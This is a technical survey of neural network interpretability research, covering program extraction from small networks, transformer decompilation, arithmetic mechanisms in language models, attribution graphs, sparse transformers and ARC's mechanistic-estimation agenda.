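MIPS produced a fully accurate program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 from examples, and 13 of MIPS's successes were tasks that it failed. Much stronger models have since appeared, so the comparison is out of date, but the 32 out of 62 is still informative. Michaud and colleagues dropped any task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so the other 30 are failures of extraction, not of training. Some are close relatives of tasks that worked:

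| Program found | No program found |
|---|---|
| Adding numbers in base 2 | Adding numbers in bases 3 to 7 |
| Parity of the last 3 bits | Parity of the last 4 bits |
| Running total modulo 3 | Running total modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8 |

Michaud and colleagues give two main reasons for failure. In some networks the hidden states were too noisy, so a few entries in the lookup tables were wrong. A person might still recognise the pattern, but the automatic search needed every entry to be right. Other networks, such as those trained to find the most common number in a list, stored information in continuously varying quantities instead of separate states, and MIPS could not represent these quantities.

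Python code isn't automatically readable, and a program that MIPS extracts may not help a person understand the network until it is simplified. For the task of adding up the last five numbers in a sequence, MIPS without simplification produced a correct program with variables that started at values such as 198, −11 and 483 and a series of sums that seemed unrelated to the task. The simplified program gave the same answers by storing the last five numbers and adding them.

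### Turning transformers back into RASP

MIPS works on recurrent networks, whereas most leading models are transformers. Compilers such as Tracr turn a RASP program into a transformer, and Huang and colleagues built a system that does the reverse. Researchers had already recovered programs from transformers compiled by Tracr and from transformers whose designs were restricted to make conversion easy. Huang and colleagues applied their system to small transformers with GPT-2's design that had been trained in the usual way.

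#### An exact translation

The D-RASP language keeps RASP's select, aggregate and elementwise operations but uses the same smooth attention weights as a real transformer. A program starts with two variables, the token at each position and the position itself. The network adds these together in one vector, so the translation has to separate them.

Layer normalisation complicates the extraction because its divisor depends on the whole vector, so changing the token part also rescales the position part. Huang and colleagues assume that a constant can replace the divisor without much effect on the model's answers. They prove that if the replacement is exact for a transformer, some D-RASP program produces exactly the same outputs.

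The proof works by multiplying out the sums. When an attention head compares a query with a key, each contains a token part and a position part, so the score splits into four:

$$(t_q + p_q)\cdot(t_k + p_k) = t_q\cdot t_k + t_q\cdot p_k + p_q\cdot t_k + p_q\cdot p_k$$

This leaves out the weight matrices. Each of the four becomes a separate `select` line in the program, with its own table of scores. People can read the table because its rows and columns stand for tokens or positions instead of unnamed directions in a vector.

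The drawback is the program's length. In a model with four heads per layer, each variable carries over unchanged and also passes through each head, so one variable becomes five. The per-position layer then doubles the number, so two variables become 20 after one layer and 20,000 after four. Each head in the last layer compares the 2,000 variables from the third layer with one another, which takes four million lines. The whole four-layer program has 16,201,616 lines, compared with 56 for a one-layer model with four heads.

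#### Cutting the program down

A program of 16 million lines is too long to learn much from, so the next step removes the lines that have little effect on the output. The system attaches an adjustable gate to each connection in the network. Gradient descent then closes as many gates as it can while keeping the outputs close to the original ones, and the system replaces whatever passed through a closed gate with a constant. The system starts with large groups of lines and divides only the groups that survive, so it never has to write out the full program.

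It then tries to replace the remaining operations with simple ones from a library, such as "attend where the key equals the query" or "keep only the largest entry". In the published programs, this worked for 34 per cent of the `select` operations and 19 per cent of the elementwise ones. A person has to interpret the rest from charts of their inputs and outputs.

Some of this resembles distillation, because gradient descent fits parts of the program to match the original model's outputs. These parts are the constants that replace layer normalisation and, often, new small networks that replace a per-position layer. The overall structure still comes from the trained weights.

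#### A program for copying

One of the clearest results is a program for copying a list in which no item appears twice. In a style close to the earlier RASP example, it is:

```
before   = select(position, position, key == query - 1)
previous = aggregate(before, token)
match    = select(previous, token, key == query)
answer   = aggregate(match, token)
```

Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6. The model reads a start marker, the list and a separator, and then has to write the list again. The first two lines label each position with the token just before it:

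| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | separator | 14 |
| Previous token | – | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | separator |

At position 5, the model has just written 14 and must write the next item. The third line searches for a position whose previous token is 14 and finds position 2. The fourth line takes the token there, 23, and the model writes it. After 23, the same lines return the token 6.

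The ends of the list need special treatment. An extra rule makes the first item follow the separator. After the last item there is nothing left to copy, so a small constant bias toward the end marker determines the output.

The program also shows that this method can fail when a token repeats. In the list 14, 23, 14, 6, two positions have 14 as their previous token. The attention splits evenly between them, so the program doesn't determine whether to write 23 or 6. Huang and colleagues did find that none of their transformers learned to copy lists with many repeats when the lists were longer than those in training. For lists in which items may repeat but pairs of neighbours don't, one extracted program kept track of three tokens at a time instead of two.

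#### Other programs

The 16-million-line program came from a network that finds the most common letter in a string. It shrank to three lines, which average the tokens seen so far, use the averages as scores, and choose the letter with the highest score. For "bab", the scores are 2/3 for b and 1/3 for a. The 56-line program for the one-layer network shrank to an equivalent three lines, so the two networks had learned the same method despite their different sizes.

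Another program checks brackets that may be nested at most four deep. It can't directly count the unclosed brackets, so it uses the start marker's share of the attention as a unit, much as Tracr's compiled networks do. It allows another opening bracket only if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing ones is less than four times the marker's share. The network learned this method through training.

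### Which transformers can be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They expected decompilation to work mainly for the networks that could handle the longer inputs, because earlier work had linked this ability to short RASP programs. The algorithmic tasks included sorting and copying, and the formal languages were sets of strings defined by simple rules, as in the bracket task.

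| | Handled longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Failed on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

A task counts as a success in these figures if at least one trained network succeeded on it. The three algorithmic tasks on which every network failed were parity, binary addition and copying with repeats.

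The pattern was a little weaker when the team trained ten networks for each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks, changing only the random seed:

| Task | Handled longer inputs | Decompiled | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common letter | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Most common bit | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Most common bit in three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 |
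| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeated items | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copying in reverse | 8 | 9 | 4 |

Having a short program and handling longer inputs usually go together, but neither guarantees the other. At least three networks had a short program but failed on longer inputs, and at least three handled longer inputs but had no program the method could find. Ten networks with different random weights often led to only one or two programs (last column), which is reassuring.

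Five of the formal-language networks handled longer inputs perfectly but could not be decompiled, because replacing their layer normalisation with a constant changed too many answers. One of them had learned brackets nested at most three deep, although the method worked for limits of two, four and twelve. A limit of three is unlikely to need a fundamentally more complicated algorithm, so this network probably used layer normalisation in a way that D-RASP can't express.

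Huang and colleagues suggest that networks that fail on longer inputs rely on many overlapping rules of thumb, which no short program can reproduce. Such a network might still follow a simple program on short inputs and become disorganised only on long ones, so the team tested six networks that were almost perfect up to 50 tokens and poor beyond 100. When the extracted program had to match only on short inputs, the method worked for three of the six. The other three were still too complicated, even though they answered nearly all the short inputs correctly, so a high score on familiar inputs does not show that a network contains a readable algorithm.

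#### What 90 per cent agreement leaves open

Decompilation counts as a success if the program and the network agree on at least 90 per cent of randomly chosen inputs. Huang and colleagues say they chose this threshold by common sense. It is stricter for tasks with long answers, because one differing token makes the whole answer a mismatch. When sorting 100 numbers, 90 per cent agreement would require about 99.9 per cent of individual tokens to match, if mismatches were independent. Finding the most common bit takes a single-token answer, so the program could differ from the network on one token in ten and still pass.

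The final programs agreed with their networks on 95 per cent of inputs on average. Some of the disagreement arises because the system picks the shortest program above the threshold, and a longer program would often match better. The choice of length doesn't seem to change the basic algorithm much. For 17 of 21 networks, all the pruned versions above the threshold had the same connections as the published one, or differed only by having extra ones or lacking some.

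The remaining 5 per cent could have a harmless cause. For example, a tiny difference in scores can change the answer when two letters are almost equally common. The mismatches could also come from a second mechanism that the network uses only for certain inputs, and that pruning removed because those inputs were rare. The average can't distinguish these cases, so one would have to collect the mismatches and check whether they have something in common. Even then, random inputs might miss a rare mechanism.

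A person could use one of these programs to explain how a network usually sorts a list, and to guess where it will fail. Replacing the network with the program would be unwise, because the program makes more mistakes. A proof about the program would also be of little use for understanding the network on inputs where the two differ.

#### Larger models

Both automatic methods have worked only on networks trained for a single, exactly defined task. Huang and colleagues' method also depends on GPT-2's way of encoding positions, which most current language models do not use. They doubt that a short RASP program could describe a whole language model, because its training data are varied and include grammar and knowledge of the world.

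The argument from incompressibility supports them, because a faithful program would have to contain every fact the model has stored, no matter how good the extraction method is.

The parts of a language model's program that aren't facts might still be short. Huang and colleagues note that language models contain attention heads that work like the copying program: they find an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieve the token that followed it. They suggest that a language model may contain many such small programs, each for a particular job, but they have not yet tried to extract one.

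## Partial accounts of the algorithms in language models

The methods that recovered whole programs from small networks do not carry over directly to language models. In a network trained only on modular addition, most neurons follow one kind of formula. A language model uses the same neurons for grammar, geography and arithmetic. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) attributes this partly to superposition, in which a model spreads each concept over many neurons because it has to represent more concepts than it has neurons.

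Weights have the same problem. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) explains that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. A label that fits a weight's role in adding numbers may be wrong for its role in every other circuit.

Unlike the modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied, a language model has too many possible inputs to test them all. Researchers usually have to guess what a part of the model does from examples that activate it, and they can guess wrong. Ameisen and colleagues thought one part detected sums ending in 5. When they tested it on every two-digit sum, they found it responded only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9.

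Some evidence suggests that a single output needs only part of the network. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* that a small subgraph, mostly from the early layers, can reproduce the model's most probable next tokens. Most research therefore studies one skill at a time. Addition is a good choice because the right answers are known and researchers can test every small sum.

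### Addition as a collection of rules

The main tool in this research is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies an internal vector from one run into the other, and sees how the answer changes. If copying a vector from the run on 36 + 59 into the run on 21 + 59 moves the answer from 80 towards 95, the vector carried information about the first number.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues used patching on four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, to find the parts that matter for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They kept those parts and replaced everything else with its average value. This preserved 96 per cent of the model's performance, measured by how strongly it favoured the right answer on problems it normally gets right. The test locates the parts that do the arithmetic but doesn't explain how they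 do it.

They then looked at single neurons and found that about 200 in each of the last 16 layers, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for any one operation. Many of these neurons followed a simple rule. For example, in 226 − 68, one neuron makes every answer between 150 and 180 more likely. If a second rule did the same for answers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 would fit both, and further rules could narrow these to the correct answer, 158. An automatic test matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one type of rule.

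The team tested whether the model uses these rules by switching off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell from about 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems that the rule covers, and by less on other problems. In a stronger test, the team chose neurons using all the rules that apply to a particular problem. Switching off 25 of these neurons per layer in Pythia-6.9B reduced accuracy almost to zero, while switching off randomly chosen neurons reduced it much less.

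This is good evidence that the neurons matter and that the labels are informative. But the labels are imprecise, because people chose the types of rule and a neuron could qualify with an overlap of just over 60 per cent. The team also expected the model to fail on problems with too few matching rules, but the failed problems had more matching rules on average than the solved ones. The rules' combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker on the failed problems.

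### Addition as rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models store numbers. They studied all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. Their formula describes a number $a$ by nine values, which are $a$ itself and

$$\cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi}{T}a\right),\ \sin\left(\tfrac{2\pi}{T}a\right) \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

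Each $T$ is a circle on which the numbers repeat after $T$ steps. With the straight line for $a$, the circles form a kind of helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by the Clock method, which Nanda and colleagues had found in small networks. For 36 + 59 it would work like this:

| $T$ | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Combined angle | Numbers at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd numbers |
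| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, 195 and so on |

Only the straight-line part can separate 95 from 195, because they share a place on every circle.

To test the helix, the researchers patched its nine values into GPT-J in place of the vector for the first number. They measured how much this raised the score of the right answer, and compared it with patching in the real vector and with a general-purpose compression of the same size:

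| Problem | Real vector | Helix | General compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| $a \div 5$, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Is $a$ odd or even? | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix recovers about 86 per cent of the real vector's effect. It does worse than the general compression on three of the other problems, so GPT-J probably stores something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

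The researchers also traced how GPT-J computes the sum. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers to the last position. The per-position layers from 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those from 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. One per cent of the neurons is enough to get 80 per cent of the prompts right. When the researchers replaced the inputs to those neurons with fitted formulas, the model kept about 75 per cent of the accuracy it had with the real values.

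The Clock method's intermediate step is to calculate products of cosines and sines, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where GPT-J does this. Their evidence is therefore stronger for how the model stores numbers than for how it adds them.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models, adds 36 and 59. Because a single neuron in the model can respond to several concepts, they first trained a substitute for the per-position layers. It has up to 30 million units, called features, but only about 235 are active at a typical token. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that per-position layer and all later ones. The features are trained to reproduce the original layers' outputs while few of them are active, which tends to make each one easier to label.

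The model with these features in place is called the replacement model, and it only roughly matches the original. For a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which left out tokens that the original predicted easily. In Haiku, the features' outputs had an average error of about 22 per cent.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement by hand. If the original layer writes 5.0 in some slot and the features write 4.2, the researchers add a fixed error term of 0.8. They also freeze the attention weights and the divisors in layer normalisation at their values for that prompt. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the original output, but only because the corrections force it to. On another prompt the layer might write 6.0 and the features 5.9, so a correction of 0.8 would be wrong.

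An attribution graph uses arrows to show how the parts of this corrected replacement affect one another on that one prompt. Each arrow's strength is the activity of the feature it starts from multiplied by the weight of the connection. The full graph can have millions of arrows, so software removes the less important ones. People then group similar features and label the groups.

#### The graph for 36 + 59

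In this graph, one path computes the last digit of the sum. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Another path estimates the sum at about 92. Together, the two paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The model needs a feature for the pair of digits because each neuron or feature adds up its inputs and becomes active only if the total passes a threshold. One that detected a sum of 5 directly from the two digits would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but not for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The input totals for the first two pairs contain the same four contributions as those for the last two, so they add up to the same amount. If both of the first two totals pass the threshold, at least one of the last two must pass it too, and the detector makes a mistake. A feature that detects a single pair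 of digits avoids this, and a later layer can combine several such features.

To test the graph, the team reversed the activity of groups of features in the original model. Reversing "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path and left the rough-size path mostly unchanged, as the graph predicts. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. But reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, where the same logic suggests 92, so the graph predicts which path will be disrupted better than it predicts the exact answer. The team did not measure how much of the model's performance the simplified diagrams account for.

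#### What the graph leaves out

Error terms have no inputs in the graph, so influence that comes from them cannot be traced any further back. In one graph that the team presents as representative, 61 per cent of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt, and the rest started at error terms. The problem is worse for unusual prompts. When someone used scrambled capital letters to ask for malware, Haiku refused. Nearly everything in the graph for the scrambled words was an error term, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

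Freezing the attention weights also hides steps that the model carries out through attention. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it chose B because features had marked B as the correct option. The graph did not show how Haiku had matched 1945 to the question.

The replacement can also reach the same result through different steps, for example by skipping a chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues checked for such differences by making the same change in both models. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew from layer to layer. A graph is therefore a source of hypotheses about the original model, each of which needs its own test.

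### Whether the explanations conflict

Some of the disagreement is about how to describe the same activity. A neuron that becomes active for sums ending in 5 can be described as following a rule or as a wave that repeats every ten numbers. Ameisen and colleagues found features much like Nikankin's rules and regard the work on helices as complementary. They also found features for numbers beginning with 9 or with 95, which waves do not describe well.

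The accounts do conflict over whether models use a single procedure. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe one algorithm. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference between models cannot explain the conflict. The graph for 36 + 59 falls between the two descriptions, because its rules feed into one another in a definite order. There is good evidence so far that models combine several partial calculations. The evidence that they use the Clock method is weaker, because the method's central step is still missing.

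Neither patching study fully explains the model's mistakes, since both teams patched only problems that the model had answered correctly. GPT-J gets only 80.5 per cent of the 10,000 sums right, so a program that added perfectly would not describe it faithfully.

The results may not extend to other models either. The models studied all represent a small number as a single token. Gemma-2-9B uses one token per digit, so it must also have a way to combine the digits. Larger models may also have learned different methods.

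### Transformers with mostly zero weights

One way to deal with superposition is to train a model that has less of it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small transformers trained on Python code. After every training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and raised the proportion of zeros during training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the model cannot easily spread a concept over many neurons.

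The team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they used adjustable gates, much as Huang and colleagues did, to find the circuit, meaning the fewest neurons and channels that could still do the task well with everything else frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss on Python code. Performance was much worse when the team deleted only the circuit, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

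The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines whether the model writes a double or single mark.

A different circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. This suggests that the model will fail on long nested lists, where the average is diluted. A nested list with 2 opening brackets in 40 tokens has an average of 0.05, lower than the 0.1 of a flat list with 1 in 10. The team confirmed that the complete model closes long nested lists with too few brackets, and that ordinary models of similar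 ability make the same mistake. Predicting this new failure is better evidence that the circuit is understood than a good match on familiar inputs would be.

These were among the easiest cases, and each took about a day of a researcher's work. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and performs better, but the team has not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the leading models.

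They also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing, ordinary one. They trained the two to match layer by layer, with simple translators, called bridges, between their internal vectors. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar test on colons had a weaker effect. As with attribution graphs, the explanation applies only to a substitute model until someone tests it on the original.

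*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights in sparse models and in ordinary ones, including Pythia-70m. It reported that a substantial share of the non-zero weights could be explained individually in the sparse models, but not in the ordinary ones.

### Complete or partial understanding

By late 2025, researchers disagreed openly about what this work should aim for. Neel Nanda, who had led the analysis of modular addition, announced in December that his team at Google DeepMind had moved away from complete reverse engineering. The team would choose practical problems and judge methods by whether they helped solve them. Progress towards complete explanations had been slower than the team had hoped, and simpler methods had sometimes done better. The team had found, for example, that a basic classifier trained on a model's internal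 vectors detected harmful requests better than one built on features similar to Anthropic's.

Attribution graphs can help explain one of a model's behaviours without an understanding of the rest of the network. Ameisen and colleagues used them to find that, in Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features for "can't answer". The "can't answer" features are active for an invented person such as Michael Batkin but not for Michael Jordan, which helps explain why a model sometimes makes things up. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used the same method to investigate a range of other behaviours in Haiku.

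A partial account cannot rule out another mechanism that matters only on rare inputs, which is the argument for seeking a more complete one. Gao and colleagues want to build a series of readable models up to the ability of GPT-3, and hope that the same small circuits recur in leading models. As a compromise, they also suggest training a bridged sparse model on one important kind of behaviour, such as deception. This would need much less computation than explaining everything, but it would have the same limits as other partial accounts.

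*AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), suggests that complete understanding is far off. The largest network that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. Despite substantial work, ARC still cannot fully explain a 432-weight network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers. Its standard is demanding, since it counts an explanation as complete only if it accounts for the network's accuracy. ARC argues that researchers who want complete explanations have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones.

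That criticism seems fair, but studying small networks cannot show whether the larger goal is possible. Gao and colleagues concede that capable language models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture. ARC's plan allows for this, because ARC is looking for an algorithm that would use a network's structure to estimate its behaviour, whether or not a person could understand the result.

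## What would count as a full explanation, and whether one always exists

Researchers who extract programs or circuits from networks have judged explanations by different standards. Huang and colleagues accepted a program that agreed with its network on 90 per cent of random inputs, while Gao and colleagues tested whether a circuit was necessary and sufficient for a task. An explanation can pass either test and still leave out something important. ARC, which published AlgZoo in January 2026, proposes a numerical standard. ARC thinks that explaining a network trained to do a task well means estimating how well it does the task by reasoning from its weights. ARC calls this a mechanistic estimate.

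### Estimating without sampling

People usually estimate a network's accuracy by running it on random inputs and counting the right answers. This assumes that the untested inputs are like the tested ones. A mechanistic estimate can't make that assumption and has to deduce the accuracy from the network's structure. Such an estimate may still be crude. For example, if a network has to pick one of ten numbers, someone who hasn't looked at its weights could estimate that it is right 10 per cent of the time.

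Exact deduction is usually too much work, so ARC makes estimates by treating quantities as unrelated until it finds a reason to connect them. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out this approach, called the presumption of independence, in 2022.

For example, near a million, about 1 number in 13.8 is prime. If $n$ and $n+2$ were unrelated, both would be prime about 1 time in $13.8^2$, or 1 in 190. But they are either both odd or both even. Half of all numbers are odd, and about 1 odd number in 6.9 is prime, so the estimate becomes $\tfrac{1}{2} \times (1/6.9)^2$, or about 1 in 95. Similar corrections for multiples of 3, 5 and larger primes bring it to about 1 in 145. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, so this kind of reasoning can give a good estimate where no proof exists.

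In a personal overview on ARC's website, Mike Winer, one of its researchers, contrasts this approach with sampling. As an example, he asks whether more of the numbers up to $2^{30}$, about a billion, have an even or an odd number of prime factors. (The number 12 has three, since $12 = 2 \times 2 \times 3$.) Each number scores +1 for even or −1 for odd, and the goal is to estimate the average score.

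Suppose someone checks 1,000 random numbers and finds 520 even and 480 odd, for a total score of 40. Sampling divides this by 1,000 and gives an average of 0.04. A mechanistic estimate divides it by $2^{30}$ and gives about 0.00000004, because the checked numbers provide no reason to expect the others to favour either side. The mechanistic estimate is much better here, since mathematicians have proved that the average tends to zero as the range grows. It would be much worse if the numbers favoured one side for a reason the estimator missed.

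Winer admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". ARC's researchers can usually agree on whether a method qualifies, but without a definition, nobody can prove or refute their broadest claims.

### Two tests of an estimate

ARC's more practical test compares a mechanistic estimate with random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. If a network's true accuracy is 95.3 per cent, a sample of 1,000 inputs typically gives an estimate within about 0.7 percentage points of that figure, and a sample of 100,000 within about 0.07. A mechanistic method passes if its average squared error is no larger than sampling's. Because an estimate for one network could be close by luck, ARC averages the error over many versions of the network, made by adding noise to the weights or retraining from other random seeds.

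ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is roughly that some mechanistic method can pass this test for any architecture and any computing budget, if it receives suitable advice about the network's structure.

The other test, surprise accounting, measures how much luck an explanation leaves unexplained. An event with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. If a network answers 20 yes-or-no questions correctly, someone who expects it to guess would count 20 bits of surprise. Suppose an explanation derives all 20 answers from three facts about the weights, each with a 1 in 4 chance of being true by luck. The three facts carry 6 bits and the answers then carry none, so the total falls from 20 to 6. Testing the network doesn't explain its answers, because checking them one at a time leaves the total at 20 bits.

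ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the amount of selection that produced it. If training found a network as good as the best of a million random ones, that selection amounts to about 20 bits, since $2^{20}$ is about a million.

### The networks that ARC understands

The AlgZoo networks that ARC has studied most are recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and give the position of the second-largest. The smallest reads two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and has two hidden units and ten weights. ARC's analysis of it led to a hand-built version that is always right. After the second number, its two units contain

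$$\max(0,\ x_1 - x_0) \quad \text{and} \quad \max(0,\ x_0 - x_1)$$

The score for the first position is the first unit's value minus the second's, and the score for the second position is the second unit's value minus the first's. With the numbers 3 and 1, the units contain 0 and 2, so the scores are −2 and 2. The network picks the second position, which is correct because 1 is the second-largest number.

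The trained network does nearly the same calculation with less tidy weights. The difference between its scores is always $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive numbers that depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four regions, the network answers correctly as long as the right one of $a_0$ and $a_1$ is larger. The other two regions contain the inputs where $x_0$ and $x_1$ are almost equal, so $a_0$ and $a_1$ must be almost equal there too. They match to within about 1 part in 2,048. This mismatch makes the network wrong on about 1 input in $2\pi \times 2{,}048$, or roughly 13,000, which is very close to the error rate ARC measured. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

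The explanation relies on these checks:

| Check | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights between hidden units is larger or smaller than 1, ignoring its sign | 4 |
| Whether $a_0$ or $a_1$ is larger in four regions | 4 |
| Near-equality of $a_0$ and $a_1$ in two regions, at 11 bits each | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of selection in training, because training probably had to make $a_0$ and $a_1$ nearly equal in those two regions. ARC did not measure that amount, so calling this network fully understood is partly a judgement.

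Checking the regions one by one wouldn't work for a much deeper network. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so writing out the checks would soon take more bits than storing the weights.

The next network reads three numbers, has 32 weights and is 98.5 per cent accurate. ARC used approximate symmetries in the network's weights to avoid checking every region separately. The resulting estimate is about as efficient as sampling, and ARC thinks it more or less understands the network, though it is less sure of this than it was for the smaller network. The analysis also led to a hand-built network with 99.99 per cent accuracy.

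### The network with 432 weights

The network that ARC does not understand reads ten numbers, has 16 hidden units and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC has worked out roughly what some of its units do. Two of them keep track of the largest number so far. Unit 2 contains the largest number before the latest one (or 0 if none was positive), and unit 4 contains the amount by which the latest number beat it. For the sequence 3, 5, 4, they contain:

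| Number just read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 |

Their sum is always the largest number so far. Other units use these two to find the largest number when one recent entry is left out. This is useful because leaving out the largest number, 5, gives the second-largest, 4. ARC extended the idea into a hand-built network with 22 hidden units, which calculates all ten of these leave-one-out values and is right 99 per cent of the time.

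The hand-built network does the task better, but it doesn't explain the trained one. ARC has described only five of the 16 hidden units, and most of the other 11 have too many strong connections to separate in the same way. The descriptions are also approximate, and less accurate for the more complicated units. ARC therefore can't yet deduce from the weights that the trained network is wrong 4.7 per cent of the time.

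ARC challenged other researchers to produce a mechanistic estimate of this network's accuracy as good as one from sampling. In a reply titled *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model*, one reader fitted a formula to the activity of some of the units, using the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. It accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation. But the reader had not yet looked at the other ten units, and described the result as "far from a complete explanation" by ARC's standards. The formula's coefficients came from observed activity, whereas a mechanistic estimate would have to derive them from the weights.

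Another reader claimed a complete solution in the comments on *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by Christiano. The reader's calculated accuracy, 0.953019, matches the sampled accuracy to all six decimal places. This is a reason for doubt, because a sampled figure contains random error and would normally match an independent calculation that closely only with over 100 billion samples. Both figures probably came from the same test inputs. The code is private, and nobody has published an independent check. In the same discussion, Christiano wrote that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone". By 12 November 2026, ARC had not announced a solution on its website.

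### Networks with random weights

ARC has made more progress on networks that nobody has trained. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied networks made only of ordinary fully connected layers with random weights. Their method takes the weights of one particular network and estimates its average output over random inputs, without running any inputs through it. (The infinite-width theory behind the neural tangent kernel mostly covers averages over many random networks instead.)

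For a single unit, we can calculate the average output exactly. Suppose its two inputs are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. If its weights are 0.6 and 0.8, the weighted sum is also normal, with mean 0 and variance $0.6^2 + 0.8^2 = 1$. If the unit replaces a negative sum with zero, its average output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40.

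Later layers are harder because their inputs no longer follow a bell curve and are related to one another. Wu and colleagues describe these inputs with quantities called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones measure how pairs of units vary together, and higher orders describe relationships among three or more units. The method calculates each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's, up to a chosen order $K$, and mostly ignores higher orders. This is a form of the presumption of independence, and it works because higher-order relationships are weak in a wide random network. The average squared error falls in proportion to $1/n^K$, where $n$ is the number of units per layer.

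Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and high enough accuracy, their best method needs about $n$ times less computation than sampling. The proof covers networks whose non-linear functions are polynomials, but the experiments used the usual function that sets negative values to zero. With 256 units per layer, the best versions were about 1,000 times better than sampling for two hidden layers, and about 10 to 100 times better for four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling at the highest order tested. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current code is often slower to run than sampling.

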